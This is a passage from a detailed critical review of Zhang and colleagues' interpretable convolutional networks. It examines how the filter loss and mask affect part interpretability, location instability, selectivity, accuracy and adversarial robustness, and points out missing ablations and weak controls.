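The third change is a new baseline. An interpretable network has one more convolutional layer than the original, which could partly explain why its filters score better, if they do. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained ordinary networks with an extra layer of 3 × 3 filters but no mask or filter loss. They trained another set with the mask but without the filter loss, to separate the effects of the two.

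The two versions describe different settings for λ and β but report identical average interpretability scores and identical accuracies for the interpretable networks. The results probably come from the same trained networks, so it is unclear which settings were used. ada-shen's code follows the journal version in using a shrinking weight and adjustable templates.

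## Do the trained filters match parts that people recognise?

The filter loss never compares the image content under a filter's peaks, so a low loss doesn't show that the filter has settled on one part. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the filters on photographs in which people had already labelled the parts of each animal, using two measures. Part interpretability measures how often a filter's active region overlaps a labelled part, and location instability measures how much the distance between the filter's peak and a labelled part varies between photographs.

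The trained filters do much better than ordinary ones on both measures. But both measures are lenient, and some of the improvement also appears in ordinary networks with an extra layer.

### Three sets of labelled animals

The part labels differ between the three datasets:

| Dataset | Animals | Part labels | Landmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part | 30 kinds | Boxes around heads and legs | Head, front legs |
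| CUB200-2011 | Birds of 200 species | Centre points of 15 body parts | Head, back, tail |
| Pascal VOC Part | Bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep | Outlines of 107 parts | Head, neck, torso |

A landmark is the centre of a labelled part. Zhang and colleagues chose the landmarks that appear most often in the test images. They used animals because animal bodies bend, which makes their parts hard to locate. They measured location instability on all three datasets, but part interpretability only on Pascal VOC Part, which has the outlines required to calculate an overlap score.

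### How part interpretability works

The overlap score comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a method for describing the filters of networks that have already been trained. Bau, Zhou and colleagues collected images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, parts and whole objects. For each filter, they kept the top 0.5% of its activations over all positions in all images, and found the image regions that these activations covered. They compared these regions with each concept's outlines by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. They summed the shared areas and the combined areas over the whole dataset before dividing, and called a filter a detector for a concept if the result was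 above 0.04.

Crowd workers also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a filter's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase described most of them. In the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, the workers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. These figures cover only the filters that raters had already found interpretable. In the lowest layer, the workers accepted 37% of the method's labels.

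Another experiment by Bau and colleagues supports scoring filters one at a time. They replaced the 256 outputs of that top layer with random mixtures, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching output fell by 80%. Single filters in an ordinary network therefore match labelled concepts far more often than random mixtures of filters do, even though some filters are polysemantic.

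Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to parts:

1. Compute the filter's feature maps on test photographs of one animal, after the ReLU and, if the network has one, the mask.
2. Keep the activations in the filter's top 0.5%.
3. Draw a disc around the position of each one, as an estimate of its receptive field, and join the discs into one region.
4. Count a part as found in a photograph if the region's IoU with the part's outline is above 0.2.
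5. For each part, work out the share of the photographs showing it in which the filter finds it. The highest share is the filter's score.

Suppose a filter finds the head in 70 of the 100 cat photographs that show a head, and the tail in 8 of the 80 that show a tail. The shares are 0.70 and 0.10, and the filter's score is the larger one, 0.70. A network's part interpretability is the average score of all the filters in the layer.

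Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 applies to a different quantity from the original 0.04, although they call it much stricter. Suppose a filter's region has an area of 100 in every photograph. Ten photographs contain a head, also with an area of 100, and the region covers 40 of it. The IoU is 40/160 = 0.25 each time, above 0.2, so the filter gets a perfect part interpretability score of 1. If we add 90 photographs that have labelled parts but no head, Network Dissection counts the region in those too. This gives 400/(1,600 + 9,000) = 0.038, below 0.04, so the filter fails. Part interpretability measures how often a filter finds a part that is present, and does not penalise the filter for firing when the part is absent.

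### The overlap results

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' averages for the single-animal networks on Pascal VOC Part, and their results for the six-animal networks with the logistic loss:

| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, interpretable | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | – | – |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.710 | 0.938 |
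| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.478 | 0.770 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.479 | 0.572 |

The score rises in 23 of the 24 single-animal comparisons and falls only for the VGG-S network on sheep, from 0.287 to 0.251. VGG-S also has the lowest average of the four interpretable networks, and its filters match their best part in only 39% of the photographs. The largest rise in a VGG-16 network is for dogs, from 0.534 to 0.900. With the softmax loss, the six-animal results are similar, and the VGG-16 score rises from 0.723 to 0.897.

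The ordinary VGG-16's score also rises, from 0.495 to 0.710, when it has to learn six animals instead of one. This gain is almost as large as the gain from making a single-animal network interpretable. Telling a cat from a dog may require more specific filters than telling a cat from random images. The scoring may contribute too, because Zhang and colleagues score each filter of a six-animal network on the animal that activates it most.

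Zhang and colleagues reported only location instability for the ordinary networks with an extra layer, so we don't know how much of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 the extra layer alone would have produced.

### What the overlap score misses

An IoU threshold favours parts that are about as large as the filter's region. In a photograph 224 pixels square, a disc-shaped region about 80 pixels across covers about 5,000 pixels. If the disc surrounds an eye that covers 300 pixels, the IoU is 300/5,000 = 0.06, so the filter doesn't match "eye" however reliably it fires there. If the whole disc lies on a head that covers 12,000 pixels, the IoU with the head is 5,000/12,000 = 0.42, so a perfect eye detector would count as a head detector.

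Zhang and colleagues merged the part labels, so "eye" is not a separate part. A cat has five parts: the head (with eyes, ears and nose), the torso (with the neck), the front legs, the back legs and the tail. A bird's wings belong to its torso. Horses, cows and sheep have four parts because the tail is left out. Merging makes it much easier for a filter to match a part, and filters that respond to different features of the face all match the head.

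A filter can also score well while responding to more than one part, which the method is meant to prevent. Suppose an ordinary filter fires on both the head and a leg of the cat, with a disc of 5,000 pixels on each. The discs overlap the head by 5,000 pixels, and the discs and head together cover 17,000, so the IoU is 0.29. The filter would get the highest possible score for the head if it did this in every photograph. Ordinary networks could therefore be less interpretable than their scores suggest.

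By contrast, the mask could raise the interpretable networks' scores even if the filters' responses stayed the same, because Zhang and colleagues score these networks after applying it. A 14 × 14 map has 196 positions, so the top 0.5% of activations averages about one position per photograph, if they set the threshold on photographs of the target animal alone. If a filter has broad peaks, all its positions above the threshold could fall in a few photographs, and it would find no parts in the rest. The mask lowers the activations next to each peak, so more of the positions above the threshold can fall in other photographs.

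The size of the disc also affects every score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods give only an approximate receptive field, and that a filter may represent a region without a name, such as the head and neck together. They write that evaluating filter interpretability "is still an open problem".

### How location instability works

Location instability avoids the problems of disc size and part names because it uses only the position of a filter's peak. If a filter always fires on the shoulder, the distance from its peak to a landmark such as the head should be similar in every photograph. Zhang and colleagues measure that distance, divide it by the diagonal of the picture, and compute the standard deviation over the 100 photographs with the filter's strongest activations. They average the result over landmarks and filters, and a lower score is better because it means the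 distances vary less.

Here are three imaginary filters in four photographs, each 300 by 400 pixels, with a diagonal of 500:

| Where the filter peaks | Distance from the head, in pixels | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| The shoulder every time | 90, 100, 100, 110 | 0.014 |
| The head twice, a hind leg twice | 10, 10, 210, 210 | 0.20 |
| Four unrelated spots | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |

The measure separates the shoulder filter from the one that mixes head and leg. But because it ignores direction, it gives the last filter a perfect score even though that filter responds to something different each time. Averaging over two or three landmarks makes this less likely, since the spot's distance from each landmark would have to stay constant.

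The measure also assumes a fairly rigid body. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a snake, whose head and tail can be close together in one photograph and far apart in another. A filter that followed the tail perfectly would look unstable if the head were the landmark. The same problem should arise, to a lesser extent, for a horse that lowers its head to graze.

*Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (2017), an earlier paper by the same research group, applied the measure to only the 20 highest-scoring photographs for each pattern. Raising the number to 100 makes the test harder, but it still leaves out the photographs on which a filter fires weakly, where it is most likely to respond to another part.

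### The location results

The location results have the control that the overlap results lack. For the bird photographs of CUB200-2011, the averages are:

| Network | Original | With an extra ordinary layer | Interpretable | Share of the drop from the extra layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.150 | 0.118 | 0.070 | 40% |
| VGG-16 | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.076 | 66% |
| VGG-M | 0.148 | 0.107 | 0.065 | 49% |
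| VGG-S | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 60% |

In a picture 224 pixels square, the distance to a landmark varies by about 43 pixels for the original VGG-16, 31 with the extra layer and 24 for the interpretable version. The extra layer, without any filter loss or mask, therefore accounts for most of the improvement in VGG-16. On the other two datasets, it accounts for only 8% to 39% of the drop. On Pascal VOC Part, for example, VGG-16's variation falls from 0.139 to 0.125 with the extra layer and to 0.096 in the interpretable version.

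Zhang and colleagues compared the original and interpretable versions of four networks on the 30 animals from ILSVRC. In all four, the interpretable version had lower instability for every animal. In VGG-16, instability fell most for squirrels, from 0.150 to 0.065, and least for turtles, from 0.150 to 0.115. It also fell substantially for zebras, from 0.153 to 0.077. This drop doesn't rule out filters that respond to stripes, which the templates can reward, because a filter that always peaks on the stripes of the haunch would stay at a steady distance from the head.

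For networks that classify several animals, the scoring method gives the ordinary networks an advantage. Zhang and colleagues score each ordinary filter on the animal for which its peak is steadiest, but each interpretable filter on its target category. The interpretable VGG-16 still does better on the six VOC animals with the logistic loss, scoring 0.073 against 0.128 for the original and 0.096 for the original with the extra layer (lower is better).

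The papers don't report the instability of a filter whose peak is equally likely to fall anywhere, but we can calculate it for a square picture. It is 0.10 for a landmark fixed in the middle of the picture and 0.14 for one halfway between the middle and the top edge. The original single-animal networks average between 0.137 and 0.150, so their peaks are hardly steadier than random points.

A filter that always peaked at the centre of the image would also score 0.10 if the landmark were equally likely to be anywhere. It would probably do better on cropped animals, because the head and torso tend to appear in certain places. The interpretable networks average 0.085 to 0.096 on the ILSVRC and VOC animals, so those scores alone don't prove that the filters follow a part. A control with fixed peaks would settle this without training another network.

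### What people called the filters

Neither measure gives a filter a name. The names that Zhang and colleagues gave by hand in the journal version, for the six single-animal VOC networks, divide up as follows:

| Animal | Torso | Head or part of the head | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 36.5% | 19.2% | 44.3% |
| Cat | 3.8% | 90.4% | 5.8% |
| Cow | 32.7% | 55.8% | 11.5% |
| Dog | 38.5% | 32.6% | 28.9% |
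| Horse | 75.0% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Sheep | 52.0% | 44.2% | 3.8% |

Most of the cat network's head filters were labelled "eye", and nearly all the rest were labelled "nose & mouth". In the horse network, by contrast, three quarters of the filters responded to the torso.

These numbers don't fit well with the same paper's claim that interpretable CNNs "usually encoded head patterns of animals". More than half of the filters match the head or its parts for only two of the six animals. The claim accompanies pictures of filters from a wider range of animals, so it may be more accurate for the ILSVRC networks.

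Zhang and colleagues explain the preference for heads through the information bottleneck, the idea that a good internal representation keeps what helps with the answer and discards the rest of the input. They propose that filters come to respond to each animal's most distinctive part, usually the head, because it leaves the least uncertainty about the category. Representing a single part also reduces the mutual information between the image and the feature maps, so the network "forgets" irrelevant detail. In the conference version, they write that this mutual information increases, which contradicts their remark about forgetting, but they correct this in the journal version. The explanation is a conjecture, since they measured neither the uncertainty nor the mutual information, and it doesn't account for the horses unless a horse's torso is more distinctive than its head.

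A part's size may also matter. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that the parts ordinary filters detect tend to be large or very distinctive for the object, such as torsos, heads and wheels. A torso also covers much of a cropped photograph, so a filter could peak at many places on it.

The names are weak evidence that the filters match recognisable parts. The percentages are all consistent with 52 filters per network, about a tenth of a VGG layer with 512 filters, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they selected them. Every column of their table adds up to 100% without an entry for "no clear part", so either they left out the filters they couldn't name or they found a name for every one. They also don't report how many people named the filters or how often those people agreed.

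Later work depends on such names. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2018), the same group named filters by looking at visualisations, then divided each classification score among the named parts. A chart of the results might attribute most of a score to the head. If some of the "head" filters respond to the neck, the chart is wrong even if the method calculates each filter's contribution correctly.

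### Using one filter as a bird detector

A filter that represents a part of a bird should be able to tell birds from other images by itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CUB200-2011. They took the highest activation in a filter's map and classified the image as a bird if it was above a threshold. For each filter they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy, then averaged over all the filters in the top convolutional layer:

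| Filters | AlexNet | VGG-M | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| Interpretable | 75.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% |

A single interpretable filter in VGG-16 is wrong on about 18% of the images, compared with 28% for an ordinary filter. This supports the claim that the filters specialise in a category, but it doesn't show that they specialise in a part, because a filter that responded to feathers anywhere on the body could do just as well.

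### Checks by other researchers

People have judged the filters of ordinary networks more carefully. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues studied an AlexNet that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect objects. For each filter and object class, they showed annotators the ten images with the highest activations, with the active regions highlighted. The annotators either named the concept that the regions systematically covered or decided that the filter had no consistent meaning, which they did for most filters. On average, 7% of the filters responded to a part of a given class, and about 10% to something else, such as a colour or an assembly of several parts.

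In a separate test, they used boxes drawn around the labelled parts of the same VOC dataset. They helped the filters in several ways, including combining them and training a correction that moved and resized each active region to fit the part. Even so, the filters matched only 34 of 105 parts. The threshold for a match was an IoU of 0.4, twice the one Zhang and colleagues used.

The ordinary AlexNet of Zhang and colleagues has a part interpretability of 0.348, so the average filter matches its best part in about a third of the photographs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the networks had different tasks. But 7% is so much lower that a moderate part interpretability probably doesn't mean that a person would recognise a part.

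The group that developed the filter loss has also expressed some doubt about the measures. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, which shares a corresponding author with the earlier papers, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) write that the earlier measures can only evaluate parts in "ball-like areas" and depend on strong assumptions about an object's structure. They designed new measures for their own method, which also covers regions such as the sky.

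Only one outside test of the interpretable CNN seems to be available. In *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) retrained it as a baseline for a network whose filters learn to match phrases such as "orange beak". They mostly compared classification accuracy, and the interpretable CNN did badly. They also object that the features of existing interpretable CNNs don't always match human concepts, and they picture two examples, one feature that covers only part of a nose region and another that spans a leg and a tail. Zhang and colleagues agree that such filters occur, but two pictures can't show how common they are.

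No one appears to have independently repeated the part interpretability or location instability results, or to have asked outside raters to judge the filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' procedure would work on an interpretable CNN without changes. It would also let raters answer that a filter has no clear meaning, an option missing from the published names.

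## How much is due to the loss and how much to the mask?

The interpretable networks have both the filter loss and the mask layer, so comparing them with ordinary networks can't separate the effects of the two. For the journal version, Zhang and colleagues also trained mask-only networks, which have the extra layer and the mask but no filter loss. Their conference paper doesn't include this comparison.

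In the top layer, filters trained with only the mask have peaks about as steady as those trained with the full method. The loss has a clearer effect in the interpretable layer below. It also concentrates the activation and makes filters more selective, but they still respond to other categories.

### Peaks in the top layer

These are the average location instabilities for the single-animal networks on Pascal VOC Part, where lower is better:

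| Network | Original | With an extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

In AlexNet, instability falls by 0.052 in total. The extra layer accounts for 0.004 of that, the mask for 0.047 and the loss for 0.001. In VGG-16, the average is slightly worse with the loss than without it.

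The results for single animals are just as mixed. Adding the loss lowers instability in 15 of the 24 comparisons, raises it in eight and leaves it unchanged in one. The largest change is an increase, from 0.087 to 0.098, for the VGG-16 that recognises cats. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 could easily be due to chance.

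They don't comment on these mask-only scores either. They discuss the loss's effect on location instability using results from the lower interpretable layer, where the loss does better.

The top-layer comparison covers only the six VOC animals, with one network per animal. There are no mask-only scores for the top layer on the other two datasets or in networks that classify several animals, so the loss may matter more there.

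### How a mask can steady peaks that it doesn't move

Multiplying a feature map by its mask doesn't move the map's peak, because the mask's largest entry is at the map's highest unit. Location instability depends only on where that unit is, so adding a mask to the top layer of a trained network would not change that layer's score.

The mask can still affect the peaks in two other ways. During training, it blocks the task gradient for any activation far from the peak, which changes what the filters learn. It also trims each map to one small area before the next layer receives it, while the top layer of an ordinary network receives activation from all over the picture.

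Comparing the two interpretable layers helps separate these effects. The lower layer receives untrimmed maps, so the masks can influence its peaks only through training. In VGG-16 on the VOC animals, adding the masks lowers its instability by 0.005, from 0.139 to 0.134. In the top layer, which also receives trimmed maps, the drop is 0.031, from 0.125 to 0.094. Most of the mask's effect on the top layer therefore probably comes from the trimmed input, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

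Trimmed input could steady a peak even if the filter hasn't learned a part. Suppose three filters in the lower layer peak in columns 5, 7 and 9 of the same row, and each has an even activation of 10 around its peak. If we ignore the constant τ, the mask leaves 10 at the peak and 7.1, 4.3 and 1.4 at one, two and three steps away. A top-layer filter that simply adds the three maps gets these totals:

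| Column | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three masked maps | 14.3 | 15.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 14.3 |

The sum peaks in the middle of the group. If the first filter's peak moves to column 4 in the next photograph, it still peaks in column 7. The top-layer filter is steadier than some of its inputs because it responds where their trimmed maps overlap most.

With hundreds of inputs, that place might often be near the middle of the animal, and so near the middle of a cropped picture. The mask-only networks score between 0.089 and 0.094, about what a peak fixed at the centre might score on cropped animals. Some of their improvement could therefore come from peaks drifting towards the centre rather than from filters following a part. This would also help to explain why all four networks score so similarly, with or without the loss.

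The published pictures of filters that follow an animal's head count against this explanation for those filters. But the pictures come from networks trained with the full method, so they can't show what a typical filter does in a network trained with only the mask. A map of where the peaks fall in each network would help settle the question.

### Peaks in the lower interpretable layer

Zhang and colleagues measured the lower layer only in VGG-16. The ordinary network in this comparison also has an extra layer on top, so all three networks are equally deep:

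| Dataset | Ordinary | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC Part, 6 animals | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part, 30 animals | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

Here the loss accounts for most of the improvement, 0.008 of the 0.013 on VOC and 0.018 of the 0.024 on ILSVRC. Adding the loss lowers instability for all thirty ILSVRC animals and for every VOC animal except cats, for which it rises by 0.001.

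The difference between the mask-only network and the full one at this layer is the best evidence that the loss itself makes filters steadier. Neither network has trimmed input here, so the averaging in the example above can't explain the difference.

The largest drop is for zebras, from 0.142 to 0.095. Without the loss, a filter that responds to stripes could peak almost anywhere on the body. The loss penalises such a filter if the zebra fills enough of the picture, so we would expect a large drop if the loss works as intended. The smallest drop is for lobsters, from 0.120 to 0.118.

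On average, though, the effect is modest. Adding the loss to the mask-only network lowers instability by 6% on VOC and 13% on ILSVRC, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "much lower" instability. Even with the loss, the lower layer's peaks are less steady than the top layer's with the mask alone.

Surprisingly, the loss has a larger effect in the lower layer, where it must change pretrained filters, than in the new top layer. The lower layer's gain also doesn't carry over to the layer above, and it is unclear why. If the top layer already averages out most of the variation in its inputs, steadier inputs would add little.

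### Semantic purity

Location instability depends only on the highest unit in a feature map. To account for the other units, Zhang and colleagues introduced semantic purity, the share of a filter's activation that lies inside the mask's positive area. They compute it before applying the mask.

In the earlier cat example, the map has activations of 10 and 7 at the head and 6 on a distant leg. Only the head activations lie inside the positive area, so the purity is 17/23 = 0.74. If training halves the leg activation to 3, the purity rises to 17/20 = 0.85.

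The averages for the single-animal networks are:

| Network | VOC, mask only | VOC, mask and loss | ILSVRC, mask only | ILSVRC, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.459 |
| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 | 0.226 | 0.420 |

Purity rises for every animal in all three networks. (The six ILSVRC scores for VGG-16 on hippos, cattle and sheep are identical to those for VGG-M on foxes, cats and lions, which is probably a copying error. The other gaps are wide enough that it doesn't change the result.)

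With the published starting value of β, the positive area covers at most 25 of the 196 units on a 14 × 14 map, so an evenly spread activation would have a purity of about 0.13. The full method does far better, but on VOC 43% of the activation in VGG-16 and 59% in VGG-S still lies outside the positive area. The later layers receive a single compact peak only because the mask removes the rest.

Purity also measures nearly the same thing that the loss trains. For an image of the target category, the loss uses a template with positive entries inside this area and negative entries outside it. A higher purity therefore shows that training with the loss achieved its immediate aim, which wasn't guaranteed because the loss has a small weight and uses a rough gradient. But higher purity is weak evidence that each filter represents one part, because a filter that peaks on the head in half of the photographs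 and on the tail in the other half can have a purity of 1.

Mask-only networks may also be an unusually easy baseline to beat, because they could become less pure than ordinary networks. In an ordinary network, a stray response to the leg reaches the classifier, and the task gradient can reduce it if it does harm. In a mask-only network, the mask hides it, so nothing in training acts on it directly. Zhang and colleagues don't report purity for ordinary networks, so the rise from 0.370 to 0.566 doesn't show how much purer the full method is than ordinary training.

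Two details of the calculation make the averages harder to interpret. First, the formula sums the activations of all filters before dividing, so filters with large activations get more weight. If one filter has a total activation of 1,000 and a purity of 0.9, and another has a total of 10 and a purity of 0.2, the combined purity is 0.89, while the simple average is 0.55. Second, the size of the positive area depends on β, which the journal version updates during training. If β ends up at different values in two networks, their scores are based on areas of different sizes.

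### Are the filters silent on other categories?

The method is meant to keep a filter inactive on every category except its own. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used networks that classify the six VOC animals. They recorded the highest activation in each feature map and averaged these peaks separately for each filter's target category and for the other categories. The ratios in this table are the target average divided by the average for other categories:

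| Network and task loss | Mask only: target / other | Ratio | Mask and loss: target / other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, logistic | 40.5 / 12.9 | 3.1 | 948.9 / 81.5 | 11.6 |
| VGG-16, softmax | 67.0 / 6.0 | 11.2 | 106.7 / 5.1 | 20.9 |
| VGG-M, logistic | 18.6 / 6.3 | 3.0 | 107.9 / 7.5 | 14.4 |
| VGG-M, softmax | 4.7 / 1.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 / 1.1 | 5.6 |
| VGG-S, logistic | 18.9 / 8.2 | 2.3 | 32.1 / 10.5 | 3.1 |
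| VGG-S, softmax | 11.5 / 2.3 | 5.0 | 18.8 / 3.1 | 6.1 |

Adding the loss to the mask raises the ratio of activation on the target category to activation on other categories in all six cases, so the loss makes filters more selective. The ratio improves mainly because the filters fire more strongly on their own category, and they still respond to other categories. The average peak on other categories falls in only one case, from 6.0 to 5.1 in VGG-16 with the softmax loss, while it stays the same in one case and rises in four. In VGG-16 with the logistic loss, it grows from 12.9 to 81.5, which is twice the average peak on the target category in the mask-only network.

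Raw activation sizes alone mean little, because a network can rescale its activations without changing its answers. With the logistic loss, VGG-16's activation on other categories falls from 32% to 9% of its activation on the target category. This gain in selectivity is substantial and probably more useful to the classifier than a lower raw activation would be.

The averages could also hide filters that are inactive most of the time. If a filter's map were blank on 90% of the images from other categories and peaked at 815 on the rest, its average would be about 81.5. The share of blank maps would show whether this happens, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

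The method's settings may partly explain why the activations grow so large. Zhang and colleagues tie the weight of the filter loss to the average peak, so higher peaks strengthen the loss. On images of the target category, the loss usually pushes the peak up further, so the two can reinforce each other. In the journal version the weight shrinks, which should slow the growth.

The choice of classification loss also affects selectivity. A mask-only VGG-16 with the softmax loss reaches a ratio of 11.2, close to the 11.6 that the full method reaches with the logistic loss. In VGG-S, switching from logistic to softmax raises the ratio from 2.3 to 5.0, while adding the filter loss raises it only to 3.1. In VGG-M, adding the filter loss has the larger effect, giving a ratio of 14.4, compared with 4.3 after the switch to softmax. Changing the classification loss can therefore sometimes make filters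 as selective as adding the filter loss does.

### The network that is missing

Zhang and colleagues never trained a network with the filter loss but without the mask. Separating the two effects would require four networks of equal depth: one with neither, one with only the mask, one with only the loss, and one with both. All four should start from the same weights, and each should be trained several times to show how much the scores vary by chance.

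For the top layer of VGG-16 on the VOC animals, we already have three of the four scores: 0.125 with neither the loss nor the mask, 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with both. If a network with only the loss also scored about 0.095, the loss and the mask would each produce the same improvement on their own. A score near 0.125 would mean the steadier peaks in that layer depend on the mask. Without a mask, stray activation would also reach the classifier, so we could see whether the two gradients together can remove it.

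Shen and colleagues later applied a different loss to the feature maps and described no mask layer. This suggests that a network can learn consistent filters without a mask, but it doesn't show what the original loss would do alone.

The lack of mask-only results matters most for part interpretability, the measure on which the full method has its largest gains. Zhang and colleagues scored the interpretable networks on masked maps. VGG-16's rise from 0.495 to 0.770 could come from the extra layer, training with the mask, scoring with the mask, or the loss. The test that used single filters to detect birds also has no mask-only results.

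Researchers could answer part of this question without training anything, by scoring the finished interpretable networks on their unmasked maps and ordinary networks on masked maps. If masking alone raised an ordinary VGG-16's score from 0.495 to, say, 0.65, more than half of the published gain could be an effect of the scoring.

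## What does the method cost, and where does it stop working?

Zhang and colleagues' interpretable networks are less accurate than ordinary ones at recognising a single kind of animal, but more accurate at telling several kinds apart. The researchers had expected a small loss of accuracy, since a filter restricted to one part can't use everything in the picture.

### One animal against everything else

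These are Zhang and colleagues' accuracies, in per cent, for networks that separate one kind of animal from other images. Each cell gives the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second:

| Network | ILSVRC, 30 animals | VOC, 6 animals | CUB200, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.28 → 95.38 | 95.40 → 93.93 | 95.59 → 95.35 |
| VGG-M | 97.34 → 95.77 | 96.82 → 94.17 | 97.34 → 96.03 |
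| VGG-S | 97.62 → 95.64 | 97.74 → 95.47 | 97.24 → 95.82 |
| VGG-16 | 98.58 → 96.67 | 98.66 → 95.39 | 98.91 → 96.51 |

Accuracy falls in all twelve comparisons. VGG-16's error rate more than triples, from 1.3% to 4.6% on the VOC animals and from 1.1% to 3.5% on birds, though the drops in accuracy look small because the networks start near 100%. On VOC, the interpretable VGG-16 is no more accurate than an ordinary AlexNet, an older and shallower network.

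The journal version also gives one accuracy per network for training with the mask but without the filter loss, apparently on the VOC animals:

| Network | Ordinary | Mask only | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.98 | 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 96.82 | 93.13 | 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 93.83 | 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 97.02 | 95.39 |

Most of the drop in accuracy occurs before the loss is added. The mask-only network is on average 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Adding the loss then raises accuracy by 1.0 point in VGG-M and 1.6 in VGG-S, lowers it by 1.6 in VGG-16, and makes almost no difference in AlexNet.

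The mask may plausibly explain the drop in accuracy, because it discards everything a filter detects away from its highest peak. But the mask-only networks also have an extra layer that starts from random weights, and Zhang and colleagues give no accuracies for ordinary networks with that layer. They also don't report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so the mixed effect of the loss could be partly due to chance.

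### Several animals at once

Networks that classify several animals show the opposite pattern:

| Network | ILSVRC, logistic | VOC, logistic | VOC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 96.73 → 97.99 | 93.88 → 96.19 | 81.93 → 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 96.98 → 98.72 | 94.05 → 96.78 | 78.15 → 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | – | 97.97 → 98.50 | 89.71 → 91.60 |

With the softmax loss, the interpretable VGG-M and VGG-S make about a third fewer errors than the ordinary versions, and VGG-16 makes about a fifth fewer.

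The logistic accuracies are harder to read because they give the share of correct answers to separate yes-or-no questions, one for each animal. If each picture shows one of thirty animals, a network that always answers "no" is right 96.67% of the time (29 out of 30). The ordinary VGG-M does barely better, at 96.73%. The interpretable version improves on this very weak baseline, getting about 0.6 answers wrong per picture instead of 1.0.

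In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain "may be because" filters with clear meanings early in training make later learning easier. They didn't test this explanation, and the journal version leaves it out, though it still reports the gain. One test would be to switch off the filter loss after the first few epochs. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should remain.

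Another possible explanation is that the extra layer helps on a harder task, but again there is no ordinary network with that layer to compare. The filter loss also uses the category labels directly, through each filter's target category, while an ordinary filter gets label information only through the layers above it. That would help most on harder tasks, since a single-animal network that is already right 98% of the time has little room to improve.

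### How easily small changes fool the network

Zhang and colleagues also ran an adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to an image's pixels that makes the network give a wrong answer. They measured the size of the change as

distortion = √( Σ (I′ − I)² / n )

where I is the original image, I′ the altered one, and n the number of values compared. This is roughly the typical change per pixel. A network that gives way at a lower distortion is easier to fool. The networks had to separate birds from random images:

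| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.00302 ± 0.00123 | 0.00243 ± 0.00120 | −20% |
| VGG-S | 0.00305 ± 0.00120 | 0.00266 ± 0.00133 | −13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.00293 ± 0.00128 | 0.00280 ± 0.00152 | −4% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all of these changes are smaller than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Both kinds of network would then be very easy to fool, though the interpretable ones are slightly easier.

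The spreads are large compared with the differences. If they are standard deviations between images, VGG-M's drop is about half a standard deviation and VGG-16's is about a tenth. Whether drops of this size could be due to chance depends on the number of images, which the paper doesn't give. With 100 images per network, VGG-M's drop would be more than three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance, while VGG-16's could easily be.

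The authors think interpretable networks are less robust because they encode only object parts and ignore textures. A network that relies on fewer kinds of evidence would have less left to use when an attack corrupts some of it. But the experiment doesn't measure texture. One could test the explanation by changing an animal's texture but not its shape and seeing which network's answers change more.

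The mask is another possible explanation. Suppose a filter's activation is 10.0 on a bird's head and 9.9 on its tail. A tiny change to the pixels can make the tail's activation the higher one, and the mask then removes the head's activation and keeps the tail's. An ordinary layer would pass on both almost unchanged. Running the same attack on the mask-only networks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

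### Assumptions built into the method

The journal version lists several limits, and each follows from a particular element of the design.

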